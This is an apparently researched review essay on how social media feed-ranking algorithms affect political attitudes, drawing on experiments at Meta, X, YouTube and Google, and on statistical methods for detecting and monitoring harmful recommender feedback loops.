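Meta and a team of outside academics ran several large experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta couldn't block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (recounted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

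In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from September 24 to December 23. On Facebook, 48.1% of posts in this feed came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed, and 18.7% came from opposing sources, compared with 20.7%. Exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

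People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, but they didn't differ significantly from the ranked-feed group in affective polarization (dislike of political opponents) or in how far apart their views on issues were. This may be because their friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends posted and shared.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the experiments, which studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For the treated group, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, whether or not they were about politics. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Posts from politically neutral sources replaced most of them, and posts from opposing sources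 rose only modestly.

None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. This may be partly because political posts were only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw.

This result limits how strong the effects in Rossi's model can be. Suppose like-minded posts have a position of 1, opposing posts −1 and all others 0. On this scale, the experiment lowered the feed's average position from 0.33 to about 0.16 or less. In the example where initial beliefs and new articles influence opinions equally, opinions would settle at least 0.09 closer to neutral. That is about 0.15 standard deviations if opinions are spread evenly over the scale, slightly more than the experiment's results allow. Either new posts influence opinions less than in the example, or Facebook supplies too little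 of people's political information to have the full effect.

A third experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Iyer's summary, people then saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but polarization again didn't change significantly. Participants also seemed to know less about the news.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

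While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking reduces misinformation compared with a chronological feed.

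The original study found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% from early November. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

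A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures don't account for the whole difference between the feeds. The ranked feed had 41% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, or 59 for every 100. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. The measures covered only a little over half of the experiment, so the difference without them could be between 22% and 41%.

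This calculation assumes that the measures didn't affect the chronological feeds and that the two datasets are comparable, but the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with at least two reports against them. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticizes metrics that depend on fact-checkers because they count everything the fact-checkers miss as trustworthy.

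*Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, Courthouse News reported. The original paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but the researchers hadn't discussed them much among themselves.

The dispute matters less for the findings on attitudes, but it means that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably affected both.

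### Recommendations and choices on YouTube

The main concern about YouTube has been that each recommendation leads to a more extreme one. Liu and colleagues tested this in experiments on people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues group these experiments with studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. A short experiment also can't test for the slow drift that many of the models predict.

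Automated accounts can follow recommendations for longer, but the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues showed that accounts that follow them blindly may behave very differently from people. Audits with "counterfactual bots" try to avoid this problem. Two bots first watch the same videos that a real person watched. One then continues to copy that person, while the other follows YouTube's recommendations. Comparing what they watch separates the recommender's influence from the person's own choices. Bots have no opinions, so these audits can't show whether the videos persuade anyone.

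### Hostile posts on Twitter

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

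The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Participants didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The ranking therefore amplified hostile posts beyond what people had chosen through the accounts they followed.

The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader. Asking people what they want could therefore reduce one problem and worsen another.

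The study measured immediate reactions to individual tweets. Someone can feel worse about a political party after reading an angry tweet but forget it by the next day, so the results don't show a lasting change in attitudes.

### Changing how much hostility people see

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether posts that express anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents affect people over a longer period. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed, so the researchers didn't need the platform's cooperation. A language model identified the posts, and the extension moved them down the feed for some people and up for others.

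After ten days, reducing hostile posts had lowered affective polarization by 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Participants with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

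Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The first favored posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved insulting or outraged posts down. The third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, the fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible sources with a range of political views.

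Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points. They reduced the study's main index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Adding news (0.044) and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042) were the only alternatives that had a statistically significant effect by themselves.

This is modest evidence because the study had ten main outcomes. If ten outcomes were unrelated and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be 40%. All five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction, but they were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group could have made all five look effective. But the result fits the larger effect that Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants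 still saw normal feeds on their phones, which probably weakened any effect.

With less divisive feeds, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X contrasts with the earlier X experiment, where people with less hostile feeds used the site less. Participants with alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially when the extension had added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

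### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when they start using one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

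| Outcome | Effect of switching to the ranked feed | Effect of switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Doesn't view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

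The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on the feed they already used. The figures for switching to the ranked feed are all statistically significant, and none of those for switching away from it are. About three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from switching away. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

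A post in the ranked feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative and 3% more likely to be liberal than a post in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed, while posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often.

The accounts people followed while using the ranked feed may explain why the effects didn't reverse. If the ranked feed leads someone to follow conservative activists, they will still see those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. A test that only turned ranking off would then find little change, even if ranking had influenced the person's opinions. The same could be true of the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, because participants had been using ranked feeds before those tests began.

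Studies in which people stop using a platform altogether give some support to this explanation, since leaving also removes posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook temporarily in 2018 reduced political polarization. A similar experiment in 2020 found a shift away from voting for Trump, but the result didn't meet the researchers' own standard for statistical significance.

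Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different from everyone else and more easily influenced by the ranked one. They tended to be older and better educated and to use X more for news. Adjusting for such differences gave similar results, but the researchers couldn't rule out others, such as personality. The change in opinions also seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

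Most participants reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always had. The researchers could check the setting only for the smaller group who installed a browser extension, and 89% of them were using the assigned feed.

### When X learns from arguments

The loop can also continue through replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) wrote *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study behind the debate over angry replies described earlier. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 to measure 19 values, such as tolerance and tradition. A browser extension collected posts from both of each user's feeds, and an AI model rated the values expressed in each post.

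Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, unlike those that the ranked feed tended to amplify. Over a 24-hour period, the posts people liked and reposted also generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to often didn't. Users often replied to disagree, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. If the algorithm treated these replies as a sign of interest, it would show users more posts like the ones that had annoyed them.

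Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. The detailed results don't support this as a general claim. Replies were a small share of interactions, so the proposed loop depends on X giving replies a lot of weight.

The mismatch was larger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that there might be more right-wing posts on X, or Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that replies caused the mismatch, because people may have replied to more posts they disliked because X was already showing them more of those posts.

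An experiment could test this by changing how much replies count for a random group of users. Nikita Bier described a similar change. He said that X had multiplied the weight given to predicted replies to friends by 15 and that "ragebait" had fallen about tenfold, 404 Media reported. If that figure is right, it is strong evidence that predicted replies were a major cause of the problem. But X hasn't published the data behind it, and other changes to the feed may have contributed.

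### Why the results differ

Some of these findings disagree less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, but Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size, so both could be correct. A change that small might matter across a country, but it would be almost impossible to notice in one person.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, in line with the 2020 studies, but found changes in views on current events. Feelings about political parties may be harder to change than opinions on a recent criminal investigation. Affective polarization did fall when researchers targeted hostile posts. Switching to a chronological feed was much less precise because it altered the amount of hostile, untrustworthy and like-minded content at once.

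A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because it gives more space to accounts that post often and depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. Reposts also add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter in February 2023, recorded about 12,200 accounts in participants' chronological feeds, including about 4,800 that the participants didn't follow.

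Effects may also depend on the platform and its owner. X's ranked feed in 2023 included many posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so they could discover new ones. The feed's political leaning may predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016.

The effects of a feed can change over time, even on a single platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) estimated that a chronological feed would have increased engagement, instead of reducing it, in about a third of the months examined. These are counterfactual estimates, not results from a field experiment, but they suggest that findings from one summer or one election may not hold at other times. X also changed its ranking in July 2026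 to make people's posts more visible to their mutual followers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). All the studies of X described here collected their data before that change.

### How much of the loop the studies observed

Most of the studies followed the effects of ranking on exposure, attitudes or both, but few followed users' behavior back to the feed.

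| Study | Duration | Effect of ranking on exposure | Effect of exposure on attitudes | Effect of behavior on later feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | Large changes in content | No significant change | Not tested |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months | Fewer like-minded posts, by design | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Milli and colleagues | About two weeks of data collection | More hostile posts | Immediate reactions only | Not tested |
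| Piccardi and colleagues | Ten days | More or fewer hostile posts, by design | Less hostility lowered affective polarization | Not tested |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months | Different posts, by design | Small fall in affective polarization | Possible, but not measured separately |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | More conservative posts | Some views became more conservative | Measured through new follows |
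| Epstein and colleagues | 24 hours of user activity | More posts that conflict with users' values | Not tested | Suggested by replies |

In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, people saw fewer like-minded posts but reacted to a larger share of the ones they did see. A recommender that learned from those reactions might start to favor like-minded posts again. The experiment couldn't show whether this would happen, because it kept ranking such posts lower. The reaction rate might also have risen only because the like-minded posts that remained were the most appealing ones.

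In the browser-extension experiment by Stray and colleagues, the extension rearranged posts only after the platform had selected them, so the platforms could still learn from participants' reactions to the altered feeds. The researchers suspect that six months was long enough for users to finish adjusting. The measured effect may therefore include several rounds of feedback between each user and the platform, but the experiment can't isolate how much those rounds contributed. It also didn't test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, in which case creators might adapt too.

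Gauthier and colleagues came closest to observing a full feedback loop. After the experiment, they compared the posts that people saw in their chronological feeds, or would have seen if their feeds had not been ranked. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. Ranking had changed what people saw, which changed whom they followed, which changed what they would see even without ranking.

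This is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show whether the effect grows or fades. If one round of recommendations leads someone to follow ten new accounts, and posts from those accounts lead them to follow five more, the loop gain is 0.5 and the effect will fade. If those posts lead them to follow twelve more, the gain is 1.2 and the effect will grow. The experiment measured only the first set of follows.

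## How to detect a harmful loop in a deployed system

Platforms already track how well their models predict clicks, how long people stay and, in some cases, how satisfied users say they are. All of these measures can improve while a loop does harm.

### Good numbers, changed people

For example, suppose a site has many readers like the one modeled by Rossi and colleagues. They all start out neutral, at 0, and respond to articles as in the earlier case, where the recommender shows 5% of articles from the less-clicked side. By chance, the recommender ends up favoring one side for about half of the readers and the other side for the rest. The readers' opinions settle at 0.45 or −0.45, with small daily fluctuations.

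| Measure | At the start | Once opinions settle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles clicked | 50% | 70% |
| Clicks and non-clicks that a good model predicts correctly | 50% | 72.5% |
| Average opinion | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Typical change in a person's opinion | 0 | 0.45 |

Engagement and accuracy have both risen, and the average opinion hasn't changed. Only the last two rows show that the readers have changed. Lanzetti and colleagues found that even the spread of opinions can stay the same if people start with varied opinions and swap positions within that range. The change is then visible only in individual histories.

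Retraining won't reveal a harmful loop either if the model is performatively stable, as Perdomo and colleagues define the term, because no other model under consideration would perform better on the data it helps to produce.

Harmful loops are hard to detect partly because, as Krauth (2022) points out in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, users' happiness is visible only through stand-ins such as clicks and ratings. Most researchers therefore test recommenders on a fixed set of past data, where recommendations can't change users. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a loop's effects may also become observable only after a model has been in use for some time.

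Dean and colleagues suggest starting from a model of the loop whose quantities can be estimated from real data, such as how strongly people respond to recommendations. A model that doesn't fit the data is also informative. For example, they cite a study that tested whether people's enjoyment of an option stays fixed and found that it doesn't. But most of the research they reviewed in 2024 tried to predict or control harmful effects, and little dealt with monitoring them.

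### Keeping some people on the old version

The most direct method is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on an older version of the system after everyone else moves to the new one. Netflix periodically does this with a small share of its members. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes one such test, in which the control group kept the earlier recommender while other members received a series of improvements. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of the improvements, which separate short tests could miss.

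Facebook has kept a holdout for much longer. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis and colleagues, uses it as a nine-year experiment on the effects of advertising. According to the paper, platforms like Facebook run thousands of tests a day and use a holdout to measure the tests' cumulative impact.

Long tests are worthwhile because effects can keep growing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes a YouTube experiment that made home page recommendations more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and this effect grew over more than four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The people consulted for *Evaluating for the long term* mostly judged short tests by whether they showed effects in the same direction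 as long ones. That is enough for deciding whether to launch a feature, but a short test would count as correct by this standard even if the harm it found doubled after the test ended.

Even a long holdout can measure the wrong thing. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a shopping recommender whose developers gave it longer and more frequently updated summaries of each customer's behavior. They kept 5% of users on the old summaries for ten months after the full release and found that the new ones raised the value of sales by 1.37%. Sales figures can't show whether customers were glad of their purchases. The two groups also shared one recommendation model and its training data, which isolated the effect of the summaries but would have hidden any effect that reached both groups through the shared model.

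People in a holdout group miss real improvements. A difference between that group and other users also doesn't show whether people have changed or are only reacting to what the system shows them that day.

### Testing after the exposure ends

Google's advertising researchers wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. They found a way to separate this learned effect from the immediate effect of changing the page. Suppose a page with more ads gets 5% more ad clicks during a test. The increase could combine 8% more clicks because there are more ads to click on and 3% fewer because people have started to ignore them.

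*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a solution in which both groups get the same page once the test is over. Any remaining difference between them must come from what people experienced during the test. In the example, only the 3% drop would be left.

This method gives an answer only at the end, often after about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group, which they drew afresh each day from people who normally saw the old page. This group saw the same new page as the long-term test group but had almost no experience with it, while the long-term group had months. The difference in behaviour between the two groups showed what people had learned so far. In ten tests of different changes to ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level quickly at first and then more slowly, at a similar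 pace in each test.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, conclude that short-term effects don't always predict long-term ones. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

The method is harder to apply to a personalized feed because people don't all see the same page. Two people on the same ranking system see different posts if one of them followed 20 new accounts during the test, and their stored histories also differ. One solution is to insert a few identical posts into everyone's feed after the test and compare the reactions. This would measure changes in how people respond, while comparing reactions to their ordinary feeds would also pick up changes in their follows and histories.

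The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how quickly an intervention's effect on users becomes mixed with the recommender's reaction. Its reminder videos first appeared below the twentieth position in the feed, so the top of the feed should have been unaffected. But someone who saw a reminder in the morning might open the app again in the evening, and by then the recommender could already have reacted. Daily averages would combine both sessions. The researchers also looked separately at the first video in each session on the first day, then tracked app use, including at night, week by week after the campaign.

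### Surveying the same people repeatedly

Clicks can't replace questions about opinions, and the opinion example shows why the same people need to answer each time. But people's answers vary even when their opinions stay the same. If each answer contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, two answers from someone whose opinion hasn't changed typically differ by 0.28. For the readers whose opinions moved to 0.45 or −0.45, the typical difference would be 0.53.

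A survey needs a comparison group whose feed hasn't changed. The average change in answers would be zero in both groups, but individual answers would vary much more in the group with the new feed. Researchers who reported only the average effect would miss this difference, even with perfect data.

Repeated surveys lose respondents over time. If the people whose opinions changed most are also the most likely to stop answering, opinions in the remaining sample will look too stable. Being asked about politics every month may also make people think about it more. Random assignment deals with these problems only if they affect both groups equally.

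### Adding small random changes

A platform can look for a loop more directly by making its own small disturbances. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. Popular results tend to be news, so the model learns to rely on clicks. The search engine then features the results it predicts are news, which brings them more clicks and makes the model rate them as even more likely to be news.

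Wager and colleagues tried a method for detecting feedback loops on a predictive system in a working search engine. Their method adds a small random number to each prediction before the search engine uses it. If results that got a positive number today have higher predictions tomorrow, there must be a loop, because the random number has no other way to affect tomorrow's prediction. If adding one point today raises tomorrow's prediction by a quarter of a point, the loop gain is 0.25. The engineers don't need to know which part of the system carries the effect.

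The uncertainty of the estimate (its standard error) is roughly:

natural variation in predictions / (size of added noise × √number of predictions)

If predictions naturally vary by ten percentage points and the platform adds noise of one point, measuring the gain to within a standard error of 0.01 takes a million predictions. If today's prediction explains most of tomorrow's, leaving three points of unexplained variation, 90,000 are enough. A large platform can easily collect that many. But comparing one day with the next can't detect a change in taste that takes months, and comparing each item with itself can miss an effect on other items.

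*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that a developer can run before training a model. For each case, a coin flip decides which of two predictions people act on. If the outcomes differ between the two groups, the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose 50% of viewers watch to the end when the prediction is "no" and 52% when it is "yes". The paper's formula then gives a sample size of about 4,800 cases per group. With that many, a typical result only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases.

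With fewer cases, real effects become undetectable. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the conditions where this happens regions of indistinguishability. The simple version of their test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a prediction made half of viewers ten percentage points more likely to finish and the other half ten points less likely, the test would detect no effect.

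### How much power does a platform have?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this kind of influence into a measure of a company's power:

performative power = the largest average change that any of the company's available actions would cause in people's data

The average counts the size of each person's change and ignores its direction, so in the opinion example it would be at least 0.45 even though the average opinion stayed at zero. A company with little performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has, while one with a lot can also gain by steering people. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues study, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition reduces it.

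Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a change, so an experiment usually measures the difference between group averages, where opposite effects cancel. It also tests only a few of the actions a company could take. Both limits lower the measured value, so the true value is at least that high.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea to online search without help from the search engines. Eighty-five people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their results before the page appeared and recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google, over about four months. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. On searches where Google shows ads or shopping boxes, adding those elements and moving the top result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

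Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Testing a search engine's ranking by whether the top result got the most clicks would therefore have supported any of the orders tried. The clicks still reflected quality to some extent, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. More importantly, the analysis assumes that the order of results in one search doesn't affect clicks in another. This is reasonable for small changes, but it rules out learning over time. The experiment measures how strongly ranking affects clicks, which is one link in the loop, but not whether those clicks change anyone's later interests.

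### Estimating loop gain from retraining

Records of past retraining can show how strong the whole loop is. In the coin example, successive models had θ = 0, 0.1 and 0.125. The first step was 0.1 and the second 0.025, so the loop gain is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that two retrainings are enough to calculate the gain in models like this one, where the response is linear. The two retrainings also show where retraining will end, in this case at the stable value of 0.133.

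The calculation works only if nothing else changed. Suppose a football tournament begins between the two retrainings and raises the underlying difference between viewers from 0.1 to 0.12. The third model then has θ = 0.145, and the steps give an estimated gain of 0.45. If the difference had fallen to 0.08 instead, the estimate would be 0.05. The environments of real platforms drift all the time, and Hardt acknowledges that the ratio then no longer isolates the feedback.

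Running two models at once avoids much of this problem. If one random group of viewers gets θ = 0 and another gets θ = 0.1, the tournament affects both groups. The difference in their behavior is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 both before and during the tournament, so dividing it by 0.1 gives the correct gain of 0.25.

Training methods can also make a model's influence on people look smaller than it is. Developers often penalize large predictions, and in Hardt's model a penalty of δ divides the gain by 1 + δ. A measured ratio of 0.5 could therefore come from a model whose influence on people is 2, trained with a penalty of 3. Retraining would still settle quickly, so quick settling is weak evidence that the effect on people is small.

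An overall figure can also hide differences between groups of users. If the gain is 1.1 for a tenth of users and 0.16 for the rest, the average is about 0.25. The loop looks weak on average, but it keeps growing for that tenth. Hardt's method can estimate the gain separately for each kind of user if there is enough data on each.

### Audits from outside

Researchers without access to a platform's systems can use test accounts to study how the recommender responds to behavior. For example, an auditor can create two identical accounts, use one to watch fitness videos to the end and the other to skip them, and then compare the feeds. Researchers can study how people respond to the feed by having volunteers install browser extensions, like those in the experiments described earlier.

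Multiplying the two results gives a rough loop gain. If ten extra minutes of viewing bring an account six more fitness videos, and six more fitness videos lead people to watch for five extra minutes, the gain is 0.5. This estimate is reliable only if the platform treats test accounts like real ones and the volunteers resemble other users.

Test accounts and volunteers may not show what ordinary users experience. A new test account has no friends or history, and platforms try to detect automated accounts. Volunteers know they are being studied, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded each person's first four days of clicks. Browser extensions also usually miss phone use. Auditors can't see the model's internal scores or the platform's other experiments unless the law or the company gives them access.

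Outside checks are still valuable because companies' own accounts are hard to verify. In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Matias and Wright (2022) noted that companies often say they have adjusted an algorithm in response to public concern, but that nobody can know what the adjustment achieved without systematic public evidence. They also doubted that anyone yet had the testing technology or staff to inspect all the adaptive algorithms in use.

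### When the comparison group changes too

All of these experiments compare people who got a change with people who didn't. That comparison is no longer valid if the change also affects the people who didn't get it, which is called a spillover.

Suppose a new feed directly raises people's hostility towards political opponents by 0.02 standard deviations, and people pick up half of any change in the average hostility around them (k = 0.5). If everyone gets the new feed, the total effect is 0.02 + 0.5 × total, so the total is 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04 standard deviations.

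| Share of people with the new feed | Change among them | Change among everyone else | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0202 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.04 | – | – |

Adding more people to the test makes the estimate of 0.02 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the full effect. A 5% holdout has the same problem, because the people in it are still influenced by everyone else. The error grows quickly with k. At k = 0.9, the full effect would be 0.2, ten times the measured one. If people react against those around them, k is negative and the test overstates the effect.

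Spillovers can also pass through people outside the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that tests on individual users can't capture how advertisers and publishers respond. Such tests also miss how creators on a video site respond.

The usual solution is to assign whole clusters, such as regions or groups of friends, to one version or the other. If 90% of the influence between people stays within their region, a regional test would measure an effect of 0.02/(1 − 0.45) = 0.036, which is most of the full effect. If only half the influence stays within the region, the test would measure 0.027. Creators with a worldwide audience remain a problem because they will mostly respond to the version most of their viewers have.

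Regional tests need far more people. For an ordinary test on individuals, a standard rule gives the number needed in each group:

people per group = 16/d²

A test needs 40,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations (d = 0.02) at the usual 5% significance level. If the same people are also surveyed beforehand, and their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, about 14,400 per group are enough.

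People in the same region tend to resemble one another, so each additional person from a region adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per region and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between regions. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 11, so detecting the regional effect of 0.036 would take about 133,000 people in 133 regions for each version. Surveying everyone in each region would still require about 121 regions per version. Few countries have that many regions with little contact between them.

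### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists treat slower recovery from small shocks as one sign that a system is about to tip into a different state. The same arithmetic applies to a feed. A disturbance shrinks by half in one step if the loop gain is 0.5, in nearly seven steps if it is 0.9, and in 69 if it is 0.99. As the gain rises, each week's figures also become more like the previous week's, and they vary more because random shocks accumulate. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 makes their variance about four times as large.

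A platform could watch for these signs in data it already has, such as the weekly share of views that go to political posts. But the signs have several other causes. A months-long election campaign makes successive weeks look alike, and a run of major news events makes the figures vary more. Weekly data also accumulate slowly. If the true gain is 0.7, estimates from a year of data are typically off by about 0.1, so a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

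False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Suppose one feed change in 100 starts a dangerous loop, and the warning catches 80% of those but goes off for 10% of harmless changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it would correctly flag 8 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones.

Many harmful loops would give no warning. In the opinion example, readers drift to opposite sides while small shocks keep fading at the same rate, with 70% remaining after each article. A loop that overshoots makes the figures swing back and forth, so successive weeks look less alike as the loop approaches instability. A large change to the ranking can push people into a different state without any gradual approach.

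Creating a small shock deliberately is more reliable than waiting for a natural one. A platform could show a random group slightly more of one harmless topic for a week and then stop. If the group views 10% more of that topic than a comparison group in the first week afterwards, 7% more in the second and 4.9% more in the third, the gain is 0.7 a week, because each week's excess is 0.7 times the previous week's. An election wouldn't distort the result, because both groups would see the same news. Repeating the test every few months would show whether recovery is slowing.

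### A monitoring plan for one feed change

Suppose a social network wants to give predicted replies more weight in its ranking. The main risk is the loop described earlier, in which angry replies bring people more hostile posts. The numbers below are illustrative. Before seeing any results, the company has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is a value judgment.

The network assigns 266 regions at random, half to the new ranking and half to the old, and surveys the same 1,000 people in each. It records normal behavior for eight weeks, then runs the new ranking for 12. It also saves a copy of the old model and of users' stored histories so that it can restore them if needed.

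| Measure | Source | Stop if, compared with the old-ranking regions, |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of political opponents | Surveys in weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 | the average is more than 0.032 standard deviations higher |
| Individual changes in either direction | The same surveys | their variance is more than 3% higher |
| Hostile posts that people see | Weekly logs | their share of views is over 10% higher two weeks running |
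| Hostile posts that people write | Weekly logs | their share of new posts is over 5% higher two weeks running |

Under a fifth rule, the network stops if the loop gain could plausibly be above 0.8 for any large group of users. It estimates the gain by adding small random numbers to its reply predictions. At a gain of 0.8, the final effect is five times the initial one.

The survey limit is based on the standard error, which is about 0.013 with 133 regions on each side. Checking four times gives four chances of a false alarm, so the limit is 2.5 standard errors instead of the usual two. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, but it also means that any one survey would detect a true effect of 0.036 only about 60% of the time.

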